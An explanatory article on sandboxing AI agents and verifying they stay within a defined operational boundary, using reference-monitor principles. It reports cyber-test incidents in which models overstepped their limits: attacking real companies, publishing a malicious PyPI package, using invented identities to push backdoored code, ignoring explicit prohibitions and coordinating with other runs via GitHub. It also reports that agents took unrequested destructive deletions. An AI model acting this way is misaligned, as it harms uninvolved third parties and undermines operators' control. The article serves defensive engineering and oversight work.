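# Sandboxing AI agents and verifying that their actions stay inside the boundary

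## How an AI agent acts on a computer and what a sandbox does

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the text it produces causes actions on a computer, such as editing files, starting programs, or sending data over a network. A sandbox is an environment that uses technical controls to limit what the programs run for the agent can affect. Engineers have long used sandboxes to limit the damage from untrusted software. With AI agents, operators also want evidence that the agent stayed inside its operational boundary (the set of effects it may have). That evidence has to come from records made while the agent was working.

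Both tasks became pressing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models under test had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 test runs, in 10 of which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

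### From text to effect

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness runs the model, carries out the tool calls in that text and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

The operator gives the model a list of tools and the form their inputs must take. To call a tool, the model includes a structured block in its reply with the tool's name and arguments. The harness reads the block, performs the operation, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may then call another tool. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Harnesses commonly keep the messages, calls and results in a transcript.

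Anthropic's *bash tool*, for example, gives a model access to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A model's reply might contain the command `ls *.py`, which lists the files in the current folder whose names end in ".py". The command has no effect until the harness passes it to the shell, and the operating system then carries it out.

The shell is a process, a running program with its own memory and its own set of open files and connections. A process can reach the disk or the network hardware only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each request to the kernel is a system call. To find the names that match `*.py`, the shell makes system calls that open the folder and read its entries. It then starts `ls` as a child process, a new process that by default inherits the shell's user identity and working folder. `ls` makes more system calls to look up the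 files and write their names to its output. The harness collects the names and passes them to the model as a tool result. If the command had been to download a software package, the child process would have made system calls to open a connection to some address, and the kernel would have sent the data out.

The text of a command can reveal very little about its effects. A UT Austin lecture on isolation gives the example of a teacher who grades homework by running a standard test command. The command loads the student's file, and the student's code then runs with the teacher's permissions. It could post the teacher's private keys to an outside address, rewrite the tests so that they all pass, starve other grading jobs of resources, or start a background process that keeps running after the grading ends. The lecture applies the same threat model to an agent that runs the build or tests of an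 unfamiliar code repository. One harmless-looking line in a transcript may therefore represent thousands of system calls, made by processes that the harness never started directly.

Some tools do not run on the operator's machine. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and one form of code execution on its own servers and sends the results to the operator's application. Limits that the operator places on local processes do not apply to these tools.

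### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox limits what the agent's processes can do through system calls. One kind of sandbox is a container, a group of processes that share the host machine's kernel but have a restricted view of its files, other processes and network. Linux containers use kernel features called namespaces, which give the processes their own view of the system, and control groups, which cap the resources they use.

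A container may isolate an agent very little, though, depending on how it is started. UT Austin's lecturers describe a container as a bundle of mechanisms and compare two ways of starting one. The first gives the container access to the host's entire disk and to the connection that controls the container software. Only the second is useful as a sandbox, because it cuts off the network, makes the file system read-only, removes special privileges, and limits memory and the number of processes.

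A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel on top of a hypervisor, a layer that shares out the physical hardware. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, executes its code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, file system and process table. The only user files this machine can access are those in the chosen workspace and a settings folder. Programs inside a virtual machine do not make system calls to the host's kernel, which is the main reason to consider a virtual machine the stronger of the two.

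### Running code that nobody has read

People can review an ordinary program before it runs, but they cannot review an agent's commands in advance because the agent writes each one during the run, based on what the last one returned. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this as a difficulty particular to testing agents, since it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it. Written procedures do not remove this uncertainty. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and several similar systems. Users extend these agents with "skills", which are descriptions of how to do a job, but the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context.

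*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. A system that only let users submit database queries was feasible on the machines of the time, provided that trustworthy people built it. But if users could write and run their own programs, no commercial system of the day could protect the data. An AI agent with shell access poses the same problem because it can also write and run programs.

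Unwanted actions can start with a mistake, such as when a model misreads the situation and deletes or overwrites the wrong thing. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern at the time.

They can also start with somebody else's instructions, hidden in material that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a code project's description file may work as a command. Training helps a good deal. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark such attacks succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but around 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The higher rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

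The third source is the agent's own pursuit of its task, without any error or attacker. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an early, mundane case. In May 2026, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that referred to documents on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and tried to subvert an internal software-package server, one of the few systems it could reach, to get access to the internet. The actions that AISI disclosed had the same cause. Those agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and AISI stresses that none of them broke out of its sandbox, because the testers had deliberately left internet access open.

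This third source has changed most as models have improved. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer errors but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Asking a person to approve each action is a weak remedy, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93% of requests. A sandbox's protection does not depend on the cause. If a password never enters the sandbox, no program inside can leak it, whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed a planted instruction or found an unforeseen route to its goal.

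### Where the harness sits

Anyone who sandboxes an AI agent has to decide which parts of the system go inside the sandbox. In Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing models, only commands go into the sandbox, while the framework itself and the connection to the model stay outside. AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research now build their own evaluations on it.

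AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its Inspect framework, describes a single tool call. The model requests a tool named `list_files` and supplies a folder name. The tool's code runs in the main evaluation process, outside the sandbox, but one line, `sandbox().exec(["ls", dir])`, makes Inspect run `ls` inside the container. Inspect waits for the command to finish, then collects its output and whether it succeeded. The tool then returns the listing, or the error, to the model.

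This arrangement separates the agent's programs from everything that governs the run: the harness's code and memory, the transcript, the keys for the model provider's service, and the code that scores the result. The container is disposable, so it can be replaced if the agent ruins it. The separation also improves reliability. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork, including the harness, inside the virtual machine, and found that any failure at startup left the product unusable. It then moved the harness out and kept code execution inside. It judged that this weakened security only minimally, because the virtual machine still controlled what the agent's code could reach.

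The older design had the advantage that, with everything inside the sandbox, no outside component could grant an exception. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command run without them. Putting the harness outside the sandbox protects the harness, but it protects the host only as long as the harness does not run the agent's commands on the host.

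The separation also does not cover everything an agent can trigger. AISI warns that starting a sandbox does not move the tools into it. A tool's code may reach the internet from the evaluation process even when the container has no network, and the container's settings do not affect Inspect's web search tool. Shared folders leave another gap, because an agent whose container can write to a folder on the host might rewrite the configuration file that sets the privileges of later runs. Inspect now blocks such sharing unless the operator overrides the block. Finally, the harness receives whatever comes out of the sandbox, and AISI expects that sandboxed agents may one day use that channel to attack Inspect's own code.

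It is now common to separate the model from the place where its actions are executed. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) find this idea under several names in recent research and commercial products. But the practice is far from universal. According to Pirch and colleagues, many OpenClaw-type agents give the model's output, tools, memory and file access the same level of trust, and their rules may be only sentences in a prompt.

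### What an enforcement mechanism has to be

The standard against which Pirch and colleagues judge these agents comes from Anderson's report. A reference monitor, in Anderson's definition, checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

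- **It is always invoked.** If some programs can run with the check suspended, those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **It is tamper-proof.** A program that can alter the check can make it approve anything.
- **It is small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Attacking the system and failing is no substitute, since in Anderson's view a failed attack leaves its security unknown.

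Anderson then applied the requirements to a real system, Honeywell's GCOS III. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

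An agent harness that inspects the text of each command checks once per tool call, and the homework example shows how much can happen after that. To be always invoked, the enforcement point has to sit beneath the processes, where every file access and connection must pass through it. This is usually the kernel, and the textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* gives system calls as its example of the requests that an enforcement mechanism authorises. To be tamper-proof, the enforcement point cannot rely on a policy file that the agent can edit.

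In practice, sandboxes fall short of the simplicity requirement. The Linux kernel runs to tens of millions of lines, and no one has analysed it in Anderson's sense. Engineers compensate by exposing as little of the kernel as possible and by trusting code that has survived years of attack. Anthropic's experience gives some support to trusting such code. It found its hypervisors and other long-established layers dependable, while a network filter it had written itself failed.

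### The same requirements for a record

Anderson's reasoning about permission also applies to any mechanism that records what an agent did. Later accounts of the reference monitor include a log of security-relevant events, which must also be tamper-proof.

A recorder that is not always invoked leaves gaps that look the same as inactivity. The transcript, for example, contains the tool calls and their results but not the system calls in between. Even the results may be incomplete. Inspect limits the output of a command to 10 megabytes by default, and AISI cautions that its built-in sandboxes keep only the last part of longer output and still report success, so the transcript can lose the beginning of the output without showing an error.

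Tampering is also a practical worry. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal systems, where, Axios reports, they could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. Reading a credential doesn't alter a log, but a log is much weaker evidence once the agent it describes has credentials for the system that produces it. Simplicity matters too, because a recorder processes data that the agent's programs have shaped. The more complex that processing is, the harder it is to show that the recorder never drops or garbles an event.

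Enforcement and recording can also interfere with each other. Companies that considered Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software could not monitor the agent. The software ran on the host, and the virtual machine that confined the agent also prevented the software from observing its activity. So far, Anthropic has responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

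## Defining the operational boundary

An operator can check whether an agent stayed inside its operational boundary only after writing that boundary down in terms a program can test. "Do not touch anything outside the project" will not do, because it leaves open what counts as touching and which programs the rule covers. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, supply a usable form almost in passing. Their paper is about training agents that work through shell commands, and an appendix specifies the sandbox in which those commands run. In slightly simplified notation, they require that

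```
writes(P) ⊆ W
reads(P)  ⊆ W ∪ R
net(P)    = ∅
wall(P)   ≤ T
```

P is the process that runs a command, plus every process it starts, directly or indirectly. The sign ⊆ means "lies within", so the first condition requires every file these processes create, change or delete to lie within W, the task's working folder. The sign ∪ joins two sets, so the second condition requires everything they read to lie in W or in R, a fixed set of system paths that they may read and execute but not alter. The set of network destinations they contact, net(P), must be empty (∅), so they may not contact any. The elapsed time while they run, wall(P), may not exceed T.

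The homework example shows why P includes the first process's descendants. Without them, the rule would stop applying as soon as that process started a second one. Su and Wen have the kernel enforce the file conditions, instead of approving particular shell commands, so the restrictions apply to every program in the chain. A watchdog process outside the sandbox kills the whole session, including any background jobs, when time runs out (after 10 seconds in their experiments).

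Su and Wen's guarantee, however, covers only commands that pass a filter, which rejects text matching known patterns for recursive deletion (erasing a folder and everything beneath it) and for fork bombs (programs that start copies of themselves until the machine can do nothing else). They need the filter because the four conditions permit both. An agent can erase all of W while writing only to W, and the conditions don't limit memory or the number of processes. An operator can add such limits in the same form, such as procs(P) ≤ 200, and have the kernel's control groups enforce them. This is more reliable than matching text, since many different commands can have the same effect. Credentials need their own entry too. The agent can't read a password in a file outside W ∪ R, but it can read one that the harness passes directly to the shell.

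The ban on all network traffic suits Su and Wen's tasks, which involve searching and editing files, but it is too strict for much ordinary programming work, where an agent may have to install a missing package. The more general condition is net(P) ⊆ N, where N is the set of destinations the agent may contact. Su and Wen's version is the special case in which N is empty. The general form is harder to enforce because, when N is not empty, each connection has to be checked instead of all outgoing traffic being treated as a violation. The condition also covers only the machines that P contacts directly, not what those machines then do at the agent's request (its transitive reach), so the operator has to examine each permitted service separately.

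### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test in a software project stored in the folder `/work/project`. It may write only in that folder. It may read the system's libraries, contact one package mirror (a server that keeps copies of published packages), and run for up to 30 minutes.

| Condition | Value for the repair job |
|---|---|
| writes(P) ⊆ W | W is `/work/project` and everything beneath it |
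| reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R | R is the system libraries, with the shell and language interpreter that the tests need |
| net(P) ⊆ N | N contains the package mirror and nothing else |
| wall(P) ≤ T | T is 30 minutes, counted from the first command |

Su and Wen apply their conditions to one command at a time. Here the time limit applies to the whole job, so P has to include the processes of every command in the run: the shell, the test runner, the project's own code, the installation scripts of any package the agent downloads, and any processes these start. P does not include tools that run outside the sandbox, such as web search, so the operator must either set separate conditions for them or leave them out.

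Once the sets are written down, it is clear whether many actions cross the boundary. A test that reads the user's private keys from the home folder crosses it, even though reading them changes nothing. A download from the package author's own website also crosses it, even if the file is harmless, as does a background process that is still running in the thirty-first minute.

Some ordinary writes fall outside W, and it is better to identify them before the run. Test runners commonly put temporary files in `/tmp` and caches in the home folder, and neither location is in W. Strictly speaking, even a script that discards its output by sending it to `/dev/null` is writing outside the project. The operator can add these paths to W or redirect the files into the project folder. Ignoring the violations as they come up is worse, because real violations will then be hard to find among the false ones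 in the log.

An agent can stay inside the boundary and still do bad work, so its change has to be reviewed separately. It could delete the failing test instead of repairing it, and all four conditions would still hold.

### Intended, stated and granted scope

The table records the *intended scope*, which is the set of effects the operator means to permit. This may differ from the *stated scope*, which is what the prompt contains about those limits, correct or not. It may also differ from the *granted access*, which is whatever the configuration lets the agent's programs do.

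Suppose the operator of the repair job writes only "fix the failing test" in the prompt and starts the container with unrestricted internet access. The intended scope is one mirror, the stated scope doesn't mention the network, and the granted access is every address on the internet. If the operator then adds "you have no internet access", the stated scope becomes false, and narrower than the intended scope. A model can infer its limits only from the prompt and the results of its actions. When these conflict, it has to guess. Good training may improve the guess, but no program enforces it. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security vendor Black Duck, quoted in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, argues that authorisation therefore has to be built into the infrastructure and not left to "the model's read of its situation".

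The operational boundary has to match the scope the operator intended. If it matched the sandbox's configuration instead, everything a misconfigured sandbox allowed would count as permitted, so an agent could never cross the boundary. If it matched the prompt, a wording mistake could turn legitimate work into a violation. But intentions are only useful as a standard when the operator has recorded them in advance. Otherwise somebody must decide afterward what the operator would have wanted.

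The access an operator grants can also be too narrow for the task. OpenAI's agent was given a spreadsheet task that was impossible with the access it had, so it looked for a way onto the internet. Operators who write down a boundary should therefore check that the task can be done inside it.

Approval requests can change the boundary in the middle of a run. Suppose the repair agent asks to download a file from a second server and the user clicks "allow". This adds the server to N for that download only, and a well-designed harness would record both the server and the purpose, along with who agreed and for how long. Users usually see only the text of a command, so someone who approves "run the tests" has not knowingly approved everything the tests do. Users can also grant only the access that is theirs to give, which for a developer includes their own files but not a login to another company's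 server.

### Crossing and escape

A crossing is any effect outside the operational boundary, whether accidental or deliberate. An escape is a crossing in which the agent defeats a technical barrier. If the repair job's test suite downloads sample data from a public website because nobody restricted the network, the agent has crossed its boundary without escaping. If the network is closed and a program exploits a flaw in the sandbox to open a connection, the agent has escaped. An attempt that the sandbox blocks is neither, but the operator will still want to know about it.

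An escape shows that a barrier needs strengthening, while a crossing without an escape usually shows that one is missing or in the wrong place. Whether an agent escaped is a poor guide to severity, because an agent can escape into an empty machine and harm nobody, or reach somebody's customer database without defeating any barrier. OpenAI's models escaped when they exploited a previously unknown software flaw on their way to Hugging Face. In the cases that Anthropic and AISI disclosed soon afterwards, no agent had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet.

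### Anthropic's misconfigured test environments

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of these runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, the model broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident from transcripts that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs involving four models.

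All of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic intended the models to attack only fictional targets inside a closed simulation, and told them in the prompts that they had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the internet. The prompts also did not list the systems in scope or limit where the models could look for the flag. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in its released products.

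The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, in an exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this never led it to stop.

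Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its simulated environment instructing employees to install a nonexistent software package. After spending many hours getting an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, it published a malicious package under that name. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real machines. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

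An internal research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses for a replacement and broke into a company's application. It eventually identified the company as real and out of scope, and stopped.

The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to leave the exercise, but had no working way to do so. It then attacked a third party's machine, apparently believing it was part of the exercise.

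In these cases, the agents clearly crossed the intended boundary, because N contained only the simulated network and net(P) included real companies' servers. They reached those servers through an open connection, without breaking out of the sandbox.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July 2026 Anthropic argued that the three incidents then known were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The argument has some merit. The testers had given the models a false premise and instructed them to attack. Such exercises often contain realistic detail, so a realistic appearance is weak evidence that a target is real. The models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, made no deliberate attempt to leave the test environment, and pursued no goal except the flag. Anthropic also noted that the newest of the three models stopped by itself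 when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic itself reported that Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, which a false belief that it had no internet access cannot explain. Anthropic's explanation was that the model thought the company was part of the challenge. In its later assessment, Anthropic found that the model had almost never questioned this assumption, which rested on little more than a shared name and the company being reachable. The model had treated the access it had been given as permission. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. This result supports both the view that the model was reckless and the view that a clearer prompt would probably have helped.

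Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then rationalized that the internet was simulated, even though the evidence suggested it was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of each action in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

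Another experiment tested whether the model's stated belief affected its actions. Researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the environment was real, such as realistic certificate details. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45%. It gave up the original route only when a line in the previous output stated explicitly that the server was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

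The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, for up to ten actions at a time, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original outcome may have been lucky. When the model had a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. The exercise was flawed because it lacked such an exit, which would have been easy to add.

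By September Anthropic had withdrawn its strong claims about what the models believed, because it had relied too heavily on their written reasoning. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, where a model is willing to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

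These positions are compatible, and asking which kind of failure the incidents were "closer to" obscures that. The open connection let the models reach real companies, and the models' conduct determined what happened to those companies. An operator deciding what to fix first should start with the connection, since closing it would have protected the companies from all four models, including the ones that ignored good evidence.

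A better prompt is not a reliable way to keep an agent in scope. Anthropic tested this by replaying runs of Mythos 5 with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier. Some of these runs contained more than a thousand actions. A statement of scope at the top of the prompt is worth including, but these figures suggest that its influence fades quickly as the model's actions accumulate.

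Anthropic's findings have limits. The company was investigating its own models, though the testing organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning, and models do not always write down everything that affects their choices. The replays covered only parts of each run, and some used simulated responses. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and it calls its evidence from inside the networks only weakly suggestive. Each model faced a different exercise, so the incidents were not a controlled comparison between models.

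### AISI's deliberate internet access

As Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes, a misconfiguration had put Anthropic's test runs online, whereas AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in the case it disclosed in August 2026. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools and have the resources that a capable human attacker would have. It compared two simulated company networks by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all, with the model developers' cyberattack filters switched off. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

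AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

One Mythos 5 agent was behind most of the activity. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it searched the internet for anything related to the exercise and found a software project whose name happened to match a keyword. Another coincidence led it to a second developer. Neither developer had any link to AISI, but the agent reasoned that malicious code planted in software one of them maintained might reach a machine inside the simulated network through an automatic update. It spent 34 hours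 trying to get the code accepted, using invented identities to vouch for it, but the maintainer closed the request.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six internet service providers of various kinds and used public relay services to make attack tools on its test machine reachable from outside. Four Mythos 5 runs also used relays this way.

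The boundary as defined so far does not exclude these actions. AISI had put no limit on N, so all 19 actions satisfied net(P) ⊆ N. A list of permitted websites would not have been enough either, because GitHub, where the agent submitted its malicious code, is also an obvious place to download tools. AISI meant to allow downloading, but the agent published code and wrote to strangers. N therefore has to contain pairs of a destination and an operation wherever a destination offers more than one operation. In the repair job, the entry becomes "download packages from the mirror", which rules out uploading anything to it.

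On that reading, the 19 actions crossed the boundary, but AISI had not written the rule down. AISI acknowledged in its technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents "what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explains that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The omission hardly matters for the worst of the actions, because no sensible reading of the task includes deceiving a stranger into accepting malicious code. The use of relay services is less clear-cut, because a human contestant with open internet access might have thought it was allowed unless a written rule prohibited it.

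In some runs the stated scope was also wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some prompts put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with such a prompt, the model tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. These attempts broke the stated rule but followed the route the exercise's designers had planned, which is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of scope. They also suggest that the problem was not simply a lack of instructions, since the model often ignored an explicit prohibition. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but that this cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents acted against outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

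A boundary that treats each run separately misses the effects runs can have on one another through a public website they can all write to. In one episode, an agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and agents in later runs found and used them. The later agents' processes were not descendants of the first agent's, so they belonged to a different P.

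AISI cautions that it observed a small number of events under unusual conditions and could not say when the agents understood that they were acting on real people. The split of 17 actions to 2 also does not measure the models' relative tendencies. Most of the 17 came from one chain of behaviour, and as The Hacker News points out, the report does not establish that AISI tested the two models under matching conditions.

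Later experiments compare the models more directly. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and that it often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed the same problems less prominently.

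Järviniemi and colleagues also edited the summary of events given to the model to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the rate of attacks. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line ended the PyPI attack by its original route. The position of the warning may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, while AISI put the information in a summary of everything the agent had done so far. But the exercises also differed, and neither experiment isolates the cause.

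Newer Claude models did better in these tests. In a separate simulation based on the earlier incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic gives some of the credit for such improvements to better training, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests.

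## Confining which files an agent can read and write

Two of the four conditions in the repair job's boundary concern files. The agent's processes may write only in W, the project folder, and may read only in W and in R, the system paths they need. A desktop operating system enforces neither condition by default, because it decides who may open a file mainly by user, and an agent that a developer starts from a terminal runs as that developer. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, writes in *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) that the agent inherits all of the user's permissions. OpenAI's account of its own coding agent, Codex, agrees. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen writes that without a sandbox Codex "can do everything the user can do".

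The repair agent could therefore read the developer's private keys, the cloud passwords in `~/.aws` (`~` is the user's home folder) and the source code of every other project on the machine, and could delete most of these files.

### Two mistaken deletions

In June 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to another drive. The agent moved it and then, without being asked, tried to delete the empty folder left behind. Windows misread the nested quotation marks in its command and ran the deletion on the root of the C: drive. The user lost about 200 GB, according to the bug report *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. Most of the installed programs disappeared, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

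The user had backed up Cursor's conversation database before reinstalling, and later used another language model to analyse it. The database held the exact command, the agent's harmless-sounding description of it ("Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd") and about 95 kilobytes of "access denied" messages for files across the drive, which deleting one empty folder would not have produced. Cursor's staff said the report matched a fault they already knew about.

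Cursor treated deleting files with the editor's file-deletion tool differently from deleting them with a shell command. The agent used the tool first, and the database shows that the user approved it. One step later, the agent's shell command ran without approval because the user had switched on automatic running. Cursor's log of deleted files does not include the shell deletion because it covers only the file-deletion tool.

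Six months earlier, Claude Code had deleted most of a Mac user's files while cleaning up an old code repository. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis, based on the user's log, that the command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three arguments are project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home folder.

Neither case involved an attacker, and the Cursor agent caused its damage while doing something nobody had asked for. Agents take unrequested actions fairly often. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a study in which agents took benign but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts.

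### Where to check an access

The simplest defence is to inspect the text of a command before the shell receives it, but that text does not yet identify any files. The shell has to interpret the quotation marks, replace `~` with the path of the home folder and fill in any variables, and the programs it starts then choose further files themselves. To stop the Cursor deletion, a checker would have had to misread the quotation marks exactly as Windows did. In *Critical incident*, another report on Cursor's forum, the company's staff explain that a chain of commands can look like a harmless copy and still end in a deletion. Similarly, according to Docker, Claude Code's permission check did not detect how destructively a command would expand in October 2025.

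Lists of forbidden commands do badly in tests. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a system in which a language model proposes ways around such a list and a sandbox runs them to see whether they work. Of 1,709 lists its developers collected from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of evasion. Cursor's deletion protection has the same weakness even without an adversary, because it mainly catches `rm` and the agent on Windows used `rmdir`.

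Text matching is less dangerous when a failure to match leaves the restrictions in place. Claude Code lets users list commands that may run outside its sandbox, and Anthropic notes that an entry for `docker` does not match a script that calls Docker internally. The script therefore stays in the sandbox. With a list of forbidden commands, the same failure would let the script run.

A harness can instead check paths in its file-editing tool. The tool receives the path of one file, so it can compare that path with W before opening the file. This avoids the difficulties of shell syntax, but it covers only the harness's own tools. A path also doesn't guarantee where a file is located. For example, a symbolic link is an entry in one folder that leads to a file somewhere else, so a path that begins with `/work/project` may lead to a file in the home folder.

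A careful harness follows any links and checks where they lead before it opens a file. Because checking and opening are separate operations, another process, perhaps a background job that the agent started earlier, may change what the file name refers to in between. The harness then opens a different file from the one it checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Checking again just before opening the file shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

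The same flaw can occur when the check is a person's decision. In an example from Rashidi, Claude Code could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project. Anthropic has since patched this fault.

The kernel can close the gap because it checks and opens the file in one system call. It follows the links to a particular file, checks whether the process may access it and, if so, opens that same file. It does this for every program, whatever the text of the original command. In the Cursor case, for example, the "access denied" messages came from the operating system, which refused to delete files that the user's account had no right to delete. Those refusals were the only effective limit on the damage, but they enforced the user's permissions, which were broader than the single folder the task needed.

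### How Landlock enforces W and R

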